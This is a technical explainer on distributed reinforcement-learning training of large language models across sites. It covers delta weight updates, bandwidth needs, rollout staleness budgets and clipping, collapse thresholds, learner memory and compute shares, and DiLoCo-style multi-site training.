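The delta updates in this test were 2.5 to 2.9 gigabytes. At 10 gigabits a second, sending one should take little more than 2 seconds, or about 4.5 seconds for both the upload and the download, but the actual total was about 31 seconds or more. Better software would shorten that total a lot, while a faster link would barely help. At 0.1 gigabits a second, a faster link would help far more than better software, and the two delta methods take almost the same time.

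PULSE spends much of its fixed time keeping an old copy of the model for comparison and converting whole checkpoints between the learner's layout and the workers'. AReaL-DTE avoids the copy by running Adam's last step backwards, calculating each previous weight from the current one and the optimizer's stored averages. It does this for a small part of the model at a time, and converts and compares that part immediately. Peng and colleagues tested a competitor's method against their own, so the gap between the two may be smaller in practice. Even with AReaL-DTE at 10 gigabits a second, a sync took 68% to 99% as long as the rest of the training step. The steps in these tests lasted less than a minute, though, and the same delay would matter much less on long programming tasks.

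### Results on real links

Before delta updates, the runs with the most dispersed machines took a long time to sync weights. INTELLECT-2 sent all 62 gigabytes of its policy through SHARDCAST, its network of relay servers, and Miahi and Belilovsky report that this took 14 minutes on average.

A test of PULSE over the public internet used one GPU as the learner and anonymous volunteers to generate the rollouts. It trained two models, each with 7 billion weights, on mathematics and programming. PULSE cut the average upload from 14 gigabytes to 108 megabytes, a factor of about 130. At 400 megabits a second, a worker needed 3.9 seconds to download, unpack, apply and check an update, compared with 281 seconds for a full checkpoint. These times leave out the learner's extraction and upload. A worker that had missed nine updates and had to start from a base checkpoint took a little over five minutes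 to catch up.

The training also raised accuracy on held-out problems by about 50 percentage points on both tasks. The factor of 130 depended partly on a learning rate of 0.000001, chosen for stability. At 0.000003, the same compression gave a factor of 79.

Miahi and Belilovsky also calculated the link speed needed to keep the GPUs busy 90% of the time, if a 7-billion-weight model syncs after every 50 seconds of work and the work stops during the transfer. Sending full checkpoints requires about 20 gigabits a second, while PULSE requires about 0.2.

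In AuroraRL, the learner sends each update to one worker per region, which forwards each piece to its neighbors as it comes in. The system adds a scheduler for workers that differ in speed and sometimes disappear. A central ledger assigns tasks in proportion to each worker's past speed, and each task has a deadline. If a worker fails, its tasks expire and go to other workers. Only workers with the current or previous version of the model can get new tasks, and a worker that has fallen behind downloads the updates it missed.

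Ruan and colleagues tested the system mainly between the United States and Canada, on Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion weights. On the 8-billion model, delta updates reduced the data per sync by a factor of 79, from about 16 gigabytes to 202 megabytes. Extraction and transfer took 7 to 12 seconds and happened entirely while the workers were generating. Five training steps took 5 minutes 9 seconds, compared with 15 minutes 48 seconds when the system sent full weights.

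Across all the models and tasks, AuroraRL processed 2.4 to 9.5 times as many tokens per second as the same setup syncing full weights. Letting the full-weight system use staler rollouts narrowed the gap but did not close it. For the largest model, a full sync took about 500 seconds, which was longer than four steps of generation.

AuroraRL also came within 8.91% of the speed of a single data center in the worst case, and within 1.31% in the best. Ruan and colleagues calculated the single-data-center speed by taking the timings from AuroraRL's own runs and replacing the transfer time with that of an 800-gigabit network. The comparison is a fair measure of how much the slow link reduces speed, but it does not show how AuroraRL would compare with a purpose-built cluster with different GPUs and software.

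The test with several regions was smaller, with four A100 GPUs generating rollouts for the 4-billion-weight model. The GPUs were first all in Canada, then one each in Canada, Japan, the Netherlands and Iceland. Spreading them out cut throughput by 13.7% with AuroraRL and by 83% with full weights, because each sync then had to wait for the slowest connection. The 8.91% figure comes from the Canadian setup, so it doesn't measure performance across four regions.

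In a mixed group of A100s and slower L40s, the scheduler also raised throughput by 26% to 36% by giving each GPU work in proportion to its speed. When the cloud provider took back one of four workers, throughput briefly dropped by almost two thirds, then settled slightly below its old level until a replacement joined.

For a model with a trillion weights, the only detailed figures come from Fireworks AI, which sells this kind of infrastructure. Its average delta update was 1.98% of the size of a full checkpoint, and over 50 updates the total traffic between regions fell by 94%. The reduction was less than 98% because the total includes occasional full checkpoints, and two of them in 50 updates would give almost exactly 94%. Average traffic is therefore about three times what the delta updates alone would require, although the full checkpoints can be sent more slowly in the background.

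Fireworks says a new version takes a few minutes to reach all rollout clusters. At 10 gigabits a second, the delta update should take 17 seconds, so either the links were slower or most of the time went into other work, as in Peng and colleagues' tests. Composer 2 is good evidence that the system works at this scale, but Fireworks has not published a comparison with a run at a single site.

### Sending the full weights, or only an adapter

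Inside a data center, developers can often send the full set of weights at every sync. Ruan and colleagues put a full sync of an 8-billion-weight model at 1.3 seconds over a network running at 100 gigabits a second, and 128 seconds at 1 gigabit. A fast network doesn't guarantee a fast sync, though. In figures that Hu and colleagues collected from other developers, Moonshot AI's Checkpoint Engine updates a trillion-weight model across thousands of GPUs in about 20 seconds, while Slime, an open-source RL framework, takes 740 seconds for a model of similar size.

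A developer can also buy enough bandwidth to send full weights between sites. StreamRL, an earlier system that separates generation from training, does this and needs dedicated links of about 80 gigabits a second between data centers, according to Ruan and colleagues. At that speed the 1,024 GiB checkpoint takes 110 seconds to send, which is acceptable if the learner updates every few minutes. A company with its own fiber between two campuses may prefer this to more complicated software. Someone renting GPUs from several cloud providers can't do it, because those providers' links typically carry 1 to 10 gigabits a second.

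Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) also reduces the traffic. The developer freezes the policy's weights and trains a small set of additional ones, called an adapter. For a block of weights with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, the adapter has $r(d + k)$ weights, where $r$ is a small number that the developer picks. If the block is 8,192 by 8,192 and $r$ is 16, the adapter has about 262,000 weights, or 0.4% of the block's 67 million. Nearly all of an adapter's weights change in each update, so Hu and colleagues' system sends the whole adapter.

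An adapter stays small whatever the learning rate, optimizer or number format, but it restricts how the policy can change during training. A developer who wants to update all the weights still needs delta updates or a faster link.

### The traffic coming back

The rollouts themselves are small. Suppose the workers generate 4,096 rollouts per update and every one reaches a limit of 32,768 tokens, for a total of 134 million tokens. Each token takes 8 bytes, 4 for the token and 4 for the probability the worker gave it, so the learner receives about 1.07 gigabytes. Sending this takes about 9 seconds at 1 gigabit a second, and the transfer is spread across the step because rollouts arrive as they finish.

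A mixture-of-experts policy can change this if the workers also return their expert choices. With 60 layers, 8 experts per token in each layer and 1 byte per choice, these choices add 480 bytes to every token and 64 gigabytes to the batch, about three times the size of Fireworks' average delta update. Sending them would take 52 seconds at 10 gigabits a second and almost 9 minutes at 1 gigabit a second.

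One byte can distinguish only 256 experts. Composer 2's base model has 384, so its records take about 1 kilobyte per token, and the same batch would produce 131 gigabytes. If the learner updates every 10 minutes, its incoming connection has to carry an average of 1.7 gigabits a second from all the sites combined for these records alone. Sending the delta updates takes only 0.3 gigabits a second per site, but every site has to receive its own copy.

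Whether a run has this traffic depends on its software. Composer 2's run had it. Hu and colleagues also train mixture-of-experts models, but the only return data they list are the attempts with their tokens and rewards, which they describe as typically lighter than the weight traffic. Ruan and colleagues call the returning rollouts very small, which is true for the models they tested because none has experts. A developer who plans a dispersed run of a mixture-of-experts model should find out what the training software returns before renting the links. Storing each choice of expert in 9 bits, which is enough for 384 experts, would cut the 131 gigabytes to 74.

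## Deciding how out of date the rollouts may be

Distance makes rollouts staler because the learner keeps updating the policy while new weights and finished rollouts are in transit. The developer therefore has to choose a staleness budget, the maximum number of updates a rollout may lag behind the policy.

### How delivery time becomes staleness

Jaghouar and colleagues compare three schedules. In the table below, generating a batch of rollouts takes one period, and training on it takes another. New weights reach the workers immediately with a one-step delay, and after a full period with a two-step delay.

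| Period | Synchronous | One-step delay | Two-step delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Generate A with version 0 | Generate A with version 0 | Generate A with version 0 |
| 2 | Train on A, producing version 1 | Generate B with version 0; train on A, producing version 1 | Generate B with version 0; train on A, producing version 1 |
| 3 | Generate B with version 1 | Generate C with version 1; train on B, producing version 2 | Generate C with version 0; train on B, producing version 2 |
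| 4 | Train on B, producing version 2 | Generate D with version 2; train on C, producing version 3 | Generate D with version 1; train on C, producing version 3 |

At the start of period 4, the learner has version 2 in both asynchronous schedules. It trains on batch C, which version 1 generated in the schedule with a one-step delay and version 0 generated in the schedule with a two-step delay. The asynchronous runs finish an update every period, while the synchronous run finishes one every second period. The asynchronous runs are still not twice as fast on the same hardware, because they have to divide their GPUs between generating rollouts and training, while a synchronous run can use all its GPUs for each job in turn.

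INTELLECT-2 used a two-step delay. In one of its main experiments, a training step took about 22 minutes. New weights took 14 minutes to reach the workers, which then needed 22 minutes to return enough checked rollouts. A batch was therefore ready 36 minutes after the learner sent out the weights used to generate it. By then the learner was partway through its second step since sending them, so it used the batch in the third step, two steps late.

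Each of those steps contained eight updates, so the rollouts were 16 to 23 updates old. Other papers count single updates, or the updates between two weight syncs, so a "delay of four" can mean different things in different papers.

Li, Ling and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* that rollouts also age without a slow link. Suppose a worker loads new weights three times during a long rollout, so that versions 10, 11, 12 and 13 each generate a quarter of it. When the rollout is complete, its tokens are 1.5 updates old on average. If it then waits in a queue for three more updates, the average rises to 4.5. Adding workers can make this worse. If they generate rollouts faster than the learner can use them, the queue grows and the rollouts in it get older.

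### What goes wrong with old rollouts

Old rollouts show what an earlier version of the policy did, so they include mistakes the current policy no longer makes and lack mistakes it has only recently started to make.

To correct for this, the learner can compare the two versions' probabilities for each token:

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{current}}(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid s_t)}$$

Here $y_t$ is the token and $s_t$ is the text before it. If the ratio is 2, the current version would write this token twice as often as the old one did, so the token should count double.

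An exact correction for a whole rollout multiplies the ratios of all its tokens. If every ratio is 1.01, the product is 2.7 after 100 tokens and about 21,000 after 1,000. If every ratio is 0.99, the product after 1,000 tokens is 0.00004. One rollout could then dominate a batch while others count for almost nothing. Real ratios fall on both sides of 1 and partly cancel out, but *BRACE* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) warns of the same exponential drift on long agentic tasks, in which the policy uses tools over many turns.

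Most methods therefore apply each token's ratio separately and limit its size. This is only an approximation, since it ignores how likely the current version would be to reach that point in the text at all. GRPO limits the ratio by clipping. For a token with advantage $A$, the learner maximizes

$$\min\big(\rho_t A,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is often 0.2. When the advantage is positive, the learner gains nothing by pushing the ratio above 1.2. When it is negative, the learner gains nothing by pushing the ratio below 0.8. A clipped token no longer affects the update.

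This does not limit the term when a token has a negative advantage and a ratio far above 1. With an advantage of −0.6 and a ratio of 100, the term is −60, and one token can distort the whole update. Jaghouar and colleagues traced many of their training failures to this problem. They capped the ratio at 4 in such cases, which changes the −60 to −2.4, and training became much more stable.

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) recommends truncating extreme ratios, which keeps every token in the update but limits its weight. *Stale but Stable* (2026) narrows the clipping range only for the stalest tokens. It argues that a narrow range for all tokens stops the policy from learning much from ordinary ones, while a wide range gives the stalest too much influence.

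Ratios can also be wrong without staleness, because the workers and the learner run different software and calculate slightly different probabilities from the same weights. When Khatri and colleagues computed the policy's final layer in 32-bit precision on both sides, their projected pass rate for very long training rose from 0.52 to 0.61. Jaghouar and colleagues found the workers' probabilities too unreliable to use, so they recalculated the old probabilities with the learner's weights at the start of each step. Their ratios therefore measured only the change within a step, not the effect of the two-step delay.

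The advantages also go out of date, and correcting the ratios does not fix them. Suppose an old version solved 4 of 16 attempts at a task, which gives each right answer an advantage of +1.7. If the current version would solve 12 of 16, a right answer should get only +0.6. *COPC* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem advantage staleness. The paper studies it in algorithms with a critic, but GRPO's group average goes out of date in the same way.

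The simplest protection is to discard rollouts that are older than the budget allows. *ECHO-2* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for dispersed runs. However, like canceling slow rollouts, discarding them based only on age means the policy learns less from long, difficult tasks.

Li and colleagues designed a filter called PACE to avoid this. It discards rollouts only when the queue is longer than necessary. It also ignores much of the age a rollout gained during generation if the policy's probabilities for the text have barely changed. In mathematics training, PACE raised average accuracy on six benchmarks by 18.7% over unfiltered asynchronous training in the same time. It matched synchronous training with 47.1% less GPU time.

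### How much delay learning tolerates

Short delays did little or no harm in several experiments. Before INTELLECT-2, Jaghouar and colleagues repeated an existing synchronous run on a model with 1.5 billion weights and a context of 2,048 tokens, then trained the same model asynchronously with delays of up to four steps. Rewards rose at the same rate in every case.

Khatri and colleagues tested longer delays on a model with 8 billion weights. Their learner paused whenever it got too far ahead of the workers, and maximum delays of four and eight steps worked equally well. They also compared two ways of running asynchronously. In the first, the workers generated a large batch and the learner made several updates from it. In the second, the workers received new weights after every update and used them to continue their unfinished rollouts. The second method reached a given pass rate with less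 compute because the GPUs spent less time idle and the rollouts were fresher.

Song, Chen and colleagues tried budgets of 3, 4, 6 and 11 updates on Qwen3-8B. Rewards and accuracy stayed within roughly 5% of the synchronous run with budgets of up to 6, but training diverged with a budget of 11.

Delay can also slow learning without making it fail. Li and colleagues found that, on the same model, admitting older rollouts slowed progress over the first 400 steps, most with a limit of 8. This doesn't necessarily contradict the equal results for four and eight steps, since a run can start slowly and catch up.

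Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest evidence of harm in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*. They trained Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion weights on mathematics, using GRPO with ordinary clipping and no further correction. They varied the learning rate and the number of updates between weight syncs. In many runs the reward suddenly collapsed, at the same points for both models.

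| Learning rate | Sync every 8 updates | Every 16 | Every 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | Collapse at update 32 | Collapse at 32 | Collapse at 32 |
| 0.0000005 | Collapse at 64 | Collapse at 64 | Collapse at 64 |
| 0.0000002 | Stable | Collapse at 160 | Collapse at 160 |
| 0.0000001 | Stable | Stable | Collapse at 320 |

Stability depended on the product of the sync interval and the learning rate. Every run with a product of 0.0000016 or less was stable, and every run at 0.0000032 or more collapsed. A developer who doubles the interval would therefore need to roughly halve the learning rate, which slows learning. Most settings had only one run, and the method can time a collapse only to the nearest sync, so the agreement in each row is less exact than it looks.

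Many of the failing runs improved at first, so a short trial can make an unstable setting look safe. Lowering the learning rate may only postpone the collapse. With Qwen3-8B and a sync every 16 updates, runs at three progressively lower learning rates collapsed at updates 64, 128 and 320. Only the lowest rate tested stayed stable, over about 800 updates.

These limits do not apply to every method. Khatri and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0000005 and a maximum delay of eight steps, close to a setting at which the Llama models collapsed at update 64, but their longest run stayed stable for all 7,400 steps. They also used a larger model and truncated ratios and made several other changes, so the difference can't be attributed to any one of them.

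Some 2026 methods tolerate much older rollouts, including on agentic tasks. *COPC* corrects both the ratios and the advantages, and kept its gains with rollouts 64 steps old. On its search task, COPC remained stable while most of the competing asynchronous methods collapsed late in training. It beat the best of them by 2.77 percentage points on search and 2.03 on mathematics with tools. The two corrections have to be tuned together, because a stronger setting for one generally works best with a weaker setting for the other.

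Zhao and colleagues report stable training with a delay of 50 updates on BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark for research with a search tool. Both results come from the inventors of the methods, and neither shows that a delay of 50 updates is safe for ordinary GRPO.

Experiments on small models are weak evidence of how large models will behave. When Jaghouar and colleagues trained models of several sizes on the same mathematics problems, the smaller ones stayed stable while both 32-billion-parameter models became increasingly unstable. The paper does not attribute this to staleness, but a model already close to instability can probably tolerate less staleness.

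Factors other than size also mattered. QwQ-32B, the starting point for INTELLECT-2, failed earlier than another model built on the same pretrained base. Jaghouar and colleagues suspect this was because QwQ had already been through RL. Their delay test used contexts of 2,048 tokens, while the main run allowed 32,000.

In a second long run, Khatri and colleagues trained Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active weights, for 7,100 steps with the same method and saw no instability. This is the best evidence that larger models also tolerate delay. It supports a delay of up to eight steps for single-turn reasoning with that method, but not for long agentic tasks.

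### How many workers a budget requires

A larger budget lets the learner publish new weights less often, so the workers spend less of their time waiting for deliveries. Song, Chen and colleagues turn this into a rule for the number of workers. Suppose the learner publishes a version every $\kappa$ updates, and each update takes $T_{\text{train}}$ seconds and uses $R$ rollouts. Delivery takes $T_{\text{delivery}}$ seconds. The workers then have $\kappa T_{\text{train}} - T_{\text{delivery}}$ seconds to generate $\kappa R$ rollouts. If each generates $\mu$ rollouts a second, the learner stays busy with at least

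$$N = \frac{\kappa R}{\mu\,(\kappa T_{\text{train}} - T_{\text{delivery}})}$$

workers. For a staleness budget of $S$ updates, ECHO-2 normally sets $\kappa = S - 1$, which leaves one update of slack for delivery and generation. If delivery takes as long as $\kappa$ updates or longer, no number of workers is enough.

Suppose the update time is 1,600 seconds and the delivery time is 1,400, both close to what the team measured for Qwen3-8B. Suppose also that each update uses 2,048 rollouts and a worker finishes one rollout every 4 seconds.

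| Staleness budget | Updates between versions | Minimum workers | With 10% spare capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 10 | 11 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| 6 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| 11 | 10 | 6 | 7 |

Raising the staleness budget from 3 to 4 saves two or three workers, while raising it from 6 to 11 saves at most one, and ECHO-2's training diverged at 11. If the learner published new weights after every update, the workers would have only 200 seconds to generate a batch, and the run would need 41 workers.

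Faster delivery has the same effect as a larger budget, without the risk to learning. If delta updates cut the delivery time to 100 seconds, a budget of 3 needs only 6 workers. The rule is conservative because it counts delivery as lost time, although workers can keep generating with the previous version during delivery.

In tests on Qwen3-8B, the learner's idle time fell to nearly zero at about the number of workers that the rule predicted. ECHO-2 sends the full weights, and workers pass them on to one another. In one comparison, delivery took 1,437 seconds this way. When every worker downloaded from the learner instead, delivery took 1,830 seconds and the learner was idle for 132 seconds per step.

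The team also removed one of eight workers from a run with no spare capacity. Throughput dropped by 12.5% when the worker failed while generating. It dropped by 16.5% when the worker failed while passing on weights, because the workers behind it had to wait for the new weights. The system recovered within about five minutes.

In these tests, average scores were close to those of a centralized system. With a budget of 3, the 8-billion-weight model averaged 35.8 on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 35.3 for the centralized system, and the 4-billion-weight model averaged 33.6, compared with 34.1. Scores on single benchmarks differed by up to 7 points, in both directions.

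ECHO-2 reached the same accuracy as the centralized systems at 33% to 36% lower cost. Much of the saving came from cheaper hardware, since its workers were RTX 5090s at $0.35 an hour, while the centralized systems ran entirely on A100s at $3.06 an hour.

The largest test used QwQ-32B. ECHO-2 generated rollouts on 76 RTX 5090s over a wide-area network, while PRIME-RL, the software behind INTELLECT-2, used 10 H100s on a fast local network. Their reward curves were similar, and ECHO-2 cost 4.6% less at list prices. The test lasted only 100 steps and did not compare different budgets. Some of the Llama runs improved for longer than that before they collapsed, so the test is weak evidence of long-term stability at this size.

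### A procedure for choosing the budget

1. Measure the time per update, the time until about 90% of the workers have installed a new version, and each worker's rollouts per second, including scoring and network delays.
2. Calculate the number of workers for several budgets. Pick the smallest budget after which a further increase saves few workers, and look for faster delivery before accepting a larger one. For ordinary GRPO, 3 or 4 updates is a reasonable place to start.
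3. Test the budget together with the learning rate, on the real model and with rollouts of the real length. Include a run with as little delay as possible for comparison.
4. Continue the chosen setting for as long as the real run will last, or at least well past the point where less stable settings collapsed.
5. Store the version and the probability of every token. Discard rollouts that exceed the budget, and check whether most of them come from long or difficult tasks.
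6. Save checkpoints often enough to return to a point before the trouble began.

During the run, the most direct warning sign is the clip fraction, the share of tokens whose ratio falls outside the clipping range. A steady rise means the current and old versions are diverging. Jaghouar and colleagues saw the clip fraction rise together with the gradient norm, the overall size of the gradient. There is no universal danger level, so the developer has to compare both with the stable test runs. If the learner recalculates the old probabilities, as in INTELLECT-2, the clip fraction doesn't reflect the staleness that comes from delivery.

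The gradient norm often grew slowly before a severe failure, especially in larger models. Jaghouar and colleagues capped it at a value between 0.05 and 0.1, which delayed the failures but did not prevent all of them.

Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens. In their test runs, entropy fell at first, then began to rise after about 150 steps, with collapse soon after. A fall in entropy alone is not a bad sign. Khatri and colleagues saw one in all their experiments, and two runs with nearly identical entropy ended with very different accuracy.

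It also helps to track the share of rollouts that reach the length limit before they finish. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, training usually became unstable when this share reached 10% to 15%. Song, Xu and colleagues measured how closely successive gradients aligned. In runs just past the stability limit, this measure stayed low until shortly before training collapsed, so a low value does not prove that a run is safe.

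These signs can have causes other than staleness. Jaghouar and colleagues traced one series of collapses to a tool that compiles the training code for speed, and the collapses stopped when they turned it off. A developer can test for staleness by rerunning from a checkpoint saved before the trouble, with a shorter delay and the same learning rate. If the signs return, the cause is more likely to be the learning rate, the data or the software.

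## Running the part that must stay together

The learner is much harder to move or divide than the rollout workers. It stores several numbers for every weight, spread over many chips, and those chips must exchange data throughout each update.

### What the learner holds

The learner usually stores the weights in both 16-bit and 32-bit precision, along with a gradient and Adam's two running averages. Miahi and Belilovsky also describe this setup. The table shows how much memory it takes for a model with one trillion weights.

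| Stored numbers | Bytes per weight | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in BF16 | 2 | 2 terabytes |
| Weights in 32-bit precision | 4 | 4 terabytes |
| Gradient in 32-bit precision | 4 | 4 terabytes |
| Adam's two running averages | 8 | 8 terabytes |
| Total | 18 | 18 terabytes |

An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so these numbers alone fill 128 of them. A rollout worker can run the same model on 8 H200s if it uses 4-bit weights.

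The learner also needs memory for intermediate results. It processes each rollout in a forward pass, which calculates the probabilities of its tokens, and a backward pass, which calculates the gradient. The backward pass uses the output of every layer from the forward pass. In INTELLECT-2, Jaghouar and colleagues saved memory by discarding most of these outputs and recalculating them when needed, which took extra computation. A developer who trains only an adapter needs far less memory, because frozen weights have no gradient or running averages. For a trillion frozen weights in BF16, the total falls to little more than 2 terabytes.

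No chip can hold all the weights, gradient and averages, so each stores a slice of them. Before calculating a layer, each chip fetches the slices it lacks from the others, then deletes them afterwards. INTELLECT-2's learner worked this way. Cursor's learner for Composer 2 also divided the experts among groups of 8 chips and the text of each long rollout among 8 chips, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*.

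When the experts are divided among chips, every layer that has experts must send tokens to the chips that hold them and then send the results back. The backward pass repeats both trips. A model with 60 such layers needs about 240 exchanges for each portion of a batch, and an update involves many portions. At 50 milliseconds per exchange, the delay would be 12 seconds per portion. Inside its data center, Cursor hides much of the delay by computing one portion while another is in transit, but this would be much harder between cities.

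The amount of data is also a problem. Suppose each chip has to fetch an eighth of a trillion-weight model, at two bytes per weight, for one forward pass. That is 250 gigabytes, which takes 5 seconds at 400 gigabits a second and 33 minutes at 1 gigabit a second.

Because the chips work in lockstep, uneven work leaves some idle. Rollouts vary a lot in length, so before every step Cursor's software distributes them so that each group of chips gets a similar amount of computation.

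### The learner's share of the run

The generation ratio is the compute spent on generating rollouts divided by the compute spent in the learner. If the ratio is $r$, the learner's share of the two is

$$\frac{1}{1+r}$$

| Generation ratio | Learner's share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 75% | Federico Cassano's theoretical figure |
| 1 | 50% | Equal compute for both |
| 4.5 | 18% | INTELLECT-2, Jaghouar and colleagues |
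| 5 | 17% | Alibaba's run on more than 3,000 GPUs, Gao and colleagues |
| 10 | 9% | Hypothetical |

Few developers disclose this ratio for large runs. Alibaba's figure is a ratio of GPU counts. Jaghouar and colleagues describe theirs as a ratio of calculations, and round it to 4 elsewhere in their paper. The infrastructure chapter of the *Composer 2 Technical Report* gives neither a ratio nor a number of chips.

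INTELLECT-2's ratio was higher because the learner skipped tasks on which all 16 attempts got the same score, so the workers kept generating attempts until they had a full batch of tasks with differing scores. If the learner skips half of the tasks, the workers must generate twice as many attempts per update. A ratio of 2 then becomes 4, and the learner's share falls from 33% to 20%.

Hard tasks can raise the ratio much more. If the policy solves a task 1% of the time, all 16 attempts fail in 85% of groups, and the workers have to generate almost seven groups for each useful one. Jaghouar and colleagues expect generation to dominate even more as tasks get harder. But a developer can avoid much of this waste by choosing tasks better. Before the INTELLECT-2 run began, the team used a smaller model to remove tasks that were too easy or too hard. A better filter would lower the ratio.

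### Calculations, chip-hours and power

A task's share of the calculations can differ greatly from its share of the chips. Generating a token takes about two calculations per active weight, and training on it takes about six, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. Cassano argues that if the learner uses every token once, generation takes one third as many calculations as training.

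By this measure, INTELLECT-2's ratio of 4.5 looks too high. The workers would have had to generate 13.5 tokens for every token the learner used, and more than 90% of the rollouts would have been discarded. The 4.5 is probably the ratio of how much computation the two groups of chips could have done while they were running.

Generation takes a bigger share when measured in chip-hours, because the chips spend much of their time reading memory. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, makes this point and adds that asynchronous RL needs another forward pass to recalculate probabilities with newer weights. Epoch AI counts this pass as inference, but in INTELLECT-2 the learner did it, which increased the learner's share.

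The next table shows three measures of one imaginary run. The assumptions are that the learner's chips reach 40% of their maximum calculation speed and the workers' chips 5%, and that a worker's chip draws 70% as much power as a learner's.

| Measure | Generation | Learner | Ratio | Learner's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculations | 2 | 6 | 0.33 | 75% |
| Chip-hours | 40 | 15 | 2.7 | 27% |
| Energy used by the chips | 28 | 15 | 1.9 | 35% |

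If better software doubled the workers' speed to 10% of the maximum, the learner's share of the chip-hours would rise from 27% to 43%. The share also depends on number formats, because chips can do the same number of calculations faster with 4-bit numbers than with 8-bit ones. Composer 2's learner used 4-bit numbers for the experts in the forward pass, to match the rollout workers, and 8-bit numbers in the backward pass.

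A developer deciding where to put the learner should compare chip-hours, and one short of electricity should compare power use. Neither can use the ratio of calculations directly. Chip counts are also misleading if the workers use cheaper or older chips than the learner.

### How large a frontier learner might be

Leading developers do not routinely publish the size of their learners, so the figures here are estimated in two ways, by working up from the size of an update and by working down from the size of a whole run.

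Training a model like Composer 2, which has 32 billion active weights, on the batch of 134 million tokens from the earlier bandwidth example takes about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ calculations. An H200 running at 30% of its maximum BF16 speed does about 3 × 10¹⁴ a second, so the update takes around 86,000 chip-seconds. The learner needs about 290 GPUs to finish it in 5 minutes. This estimate leaves out the extra forward passes and the computation for attention over long texts, so the real number would be higher. The cluster would still be modest, at a few times the 128 GPUs that the memory requires.

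The largest runs need far more GPUs for the learner. xAI's RL job on 200,000 GPUs, if it used the same chips throughout, would have had a learner of about 18,000 GPUs at a ratio of 10, 33,000 at 5 and 100,000 at 1. The bottom-up method gives a similar result, about 29,000 GPUs, for a run with ten times as many active weights and ten times as many tokens per update.

The learner therefore probably needs several hundred GPUs for a run like Composer 2 and tens of thousands for the largest runs. At 1.5 kilowatts per GPU, including cooling, the largest would need tens of megawatts. The ratio is the biggest source of uncertainty. If Cassano's argument applies to the best future systems, most of a large run would be in the learner.

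### How DiLoCo splits training between sites

Distributed Low-Communication training (DiLoCo) lets several sites train one model without exchanging gradients at every update. Researchers at Google DeepMind developed it for pretraining. Each site has its own complete learner, and a round works as follows:

1. All sites start from the same weights, and each has its own share of the data.
2. Each site makes a number of local updates, $H$, with an ordinary optimizer such as Adam. The sites don't communicate during this time.
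3. Each site subtracts its final weights from the starting weights. The result, called a pseudo-gradient, describes the whole change it made.
4. The sites exchange their pseudo-gradients and average them.
5. An outer optimizer applies the average to the starting weights. It uses momentum, so it also continues partly in the direction of earlier rounds.
6. Every site loads the new weights and begins the next round.

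Suppose a weight starts at 0.500, and two sites change it to 0.510 and 0.506. The average change is +0.008. Miahi and Belilovsky set the outer optimizer's step size to 0.7 and its momentum to 0.9, so in the first round it moves the weight by 1.33 times the average change, to about 0.5106.

If the sites make 100 local updates per round, they exchange data a hundredth as often. Epoch AI reports that the original DiLoCo experiments used up to 500 updates per round with only a small loss in performance.

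Each exchange still causes a burst of traffic because the sites send all their pseudo-gradients at once. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the model into fragments and synchronizes them at different times. The sites can keep training while a fragment is in transit, but they still have to progress at a similar pace.

The latest version, described in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026), removes that requirement by adding a central program, the syncer, that runs on ordinary processors. The syncer collects a fragment from each site that is ready, merges these fragments and sends back the result. A slow or failed site does not hold up the others, and when it returns it receives the updates it missed. The syncer gives more weight to sites that have processed more tokens since their last exchange.

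Waiting briefly for slower sites worked better than waiting for all of them or not waiting at all. In a test with a 2-billion-weight model and two generations of Google's TPU chips, waiting for all eight learners gave an average text score of 54.4, but the chips did useful work only 84% of the time. Letting the syncer go ahead as soon as one learner was ready raised useful work to 100% but lowered the score to 51.4. Adding a brief grace period for the others raised the score to 55.3 and kept the chips fully busy.

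### What splitting costs in quality

The sites start from the same model but train on different data, so their changes to it partly conflict. Douillard, Rush and colleagues found that these changes, called pseudo-gradients, are almost at right angles to one another. Averaging them therefore produces a shorter change, half the length of a single site's with 4 sites and a quarter with 16. To correct for this, they average the lengths and directions separately for most of the model, which greatly improved results with 16 learners.

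Epoch AI estimates the remaining loss of efficiency from an earlier scaling study of DiLoCo, in which training across 8 sites took 1.5 times as much compute as training at one site for the same result. If every eightfold increase in sites multiplies the compute needed by another 1.5, training across 10,000 sites would take six times as much as training at one. Epoch AI calls this calculation naive, and nobody has tested it at that scale. The figure for 8 sites is more relevant to a company with a few large campuses.

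The 2026 results are better. Douillard, Rush and colleagues compared ordinary data parallelism with eight decoupled learners, training a model with 5 billion weights on a trillion tokens. They also simulated the failures expected among 1.2 million chips if each failed about once a year.

| Method | Simulated failures | Text score | Vision score | Time spent on useful work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | None | 70.1 | 58.7 | 100% |
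| Eight decoupled learners | None | 69.8 | 58.8 | 100% |
| Data parallelism | 1.2 million chips | 69.7 | 59.4 | 58% |
| Eight decoupled learners | 1.2 million chips | 69.8 | 58.6 | 88% |

The scores also stayed close for models with up to 9 billion weights and for mixture-of-experts models with up to 3.8 billion active weights. These models are small by frontier standards. The team argues that the gap shrinks as models grow, which would help large runs, but its evidence doesn't extend beyond these sizes.

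The team gave three of the 5-billion-weight models the same light post-training, with mixed results. Without simulated failures, the decoupled model scored 18.6 on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test, compared with 21.4 for the data-parallel model. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the decoupled model scored 35.4 and the data-parallel model scored 23.8. The decoupled model trained with simulated failures scored 28.7 on GSM8K, so differences of several points may be noise.

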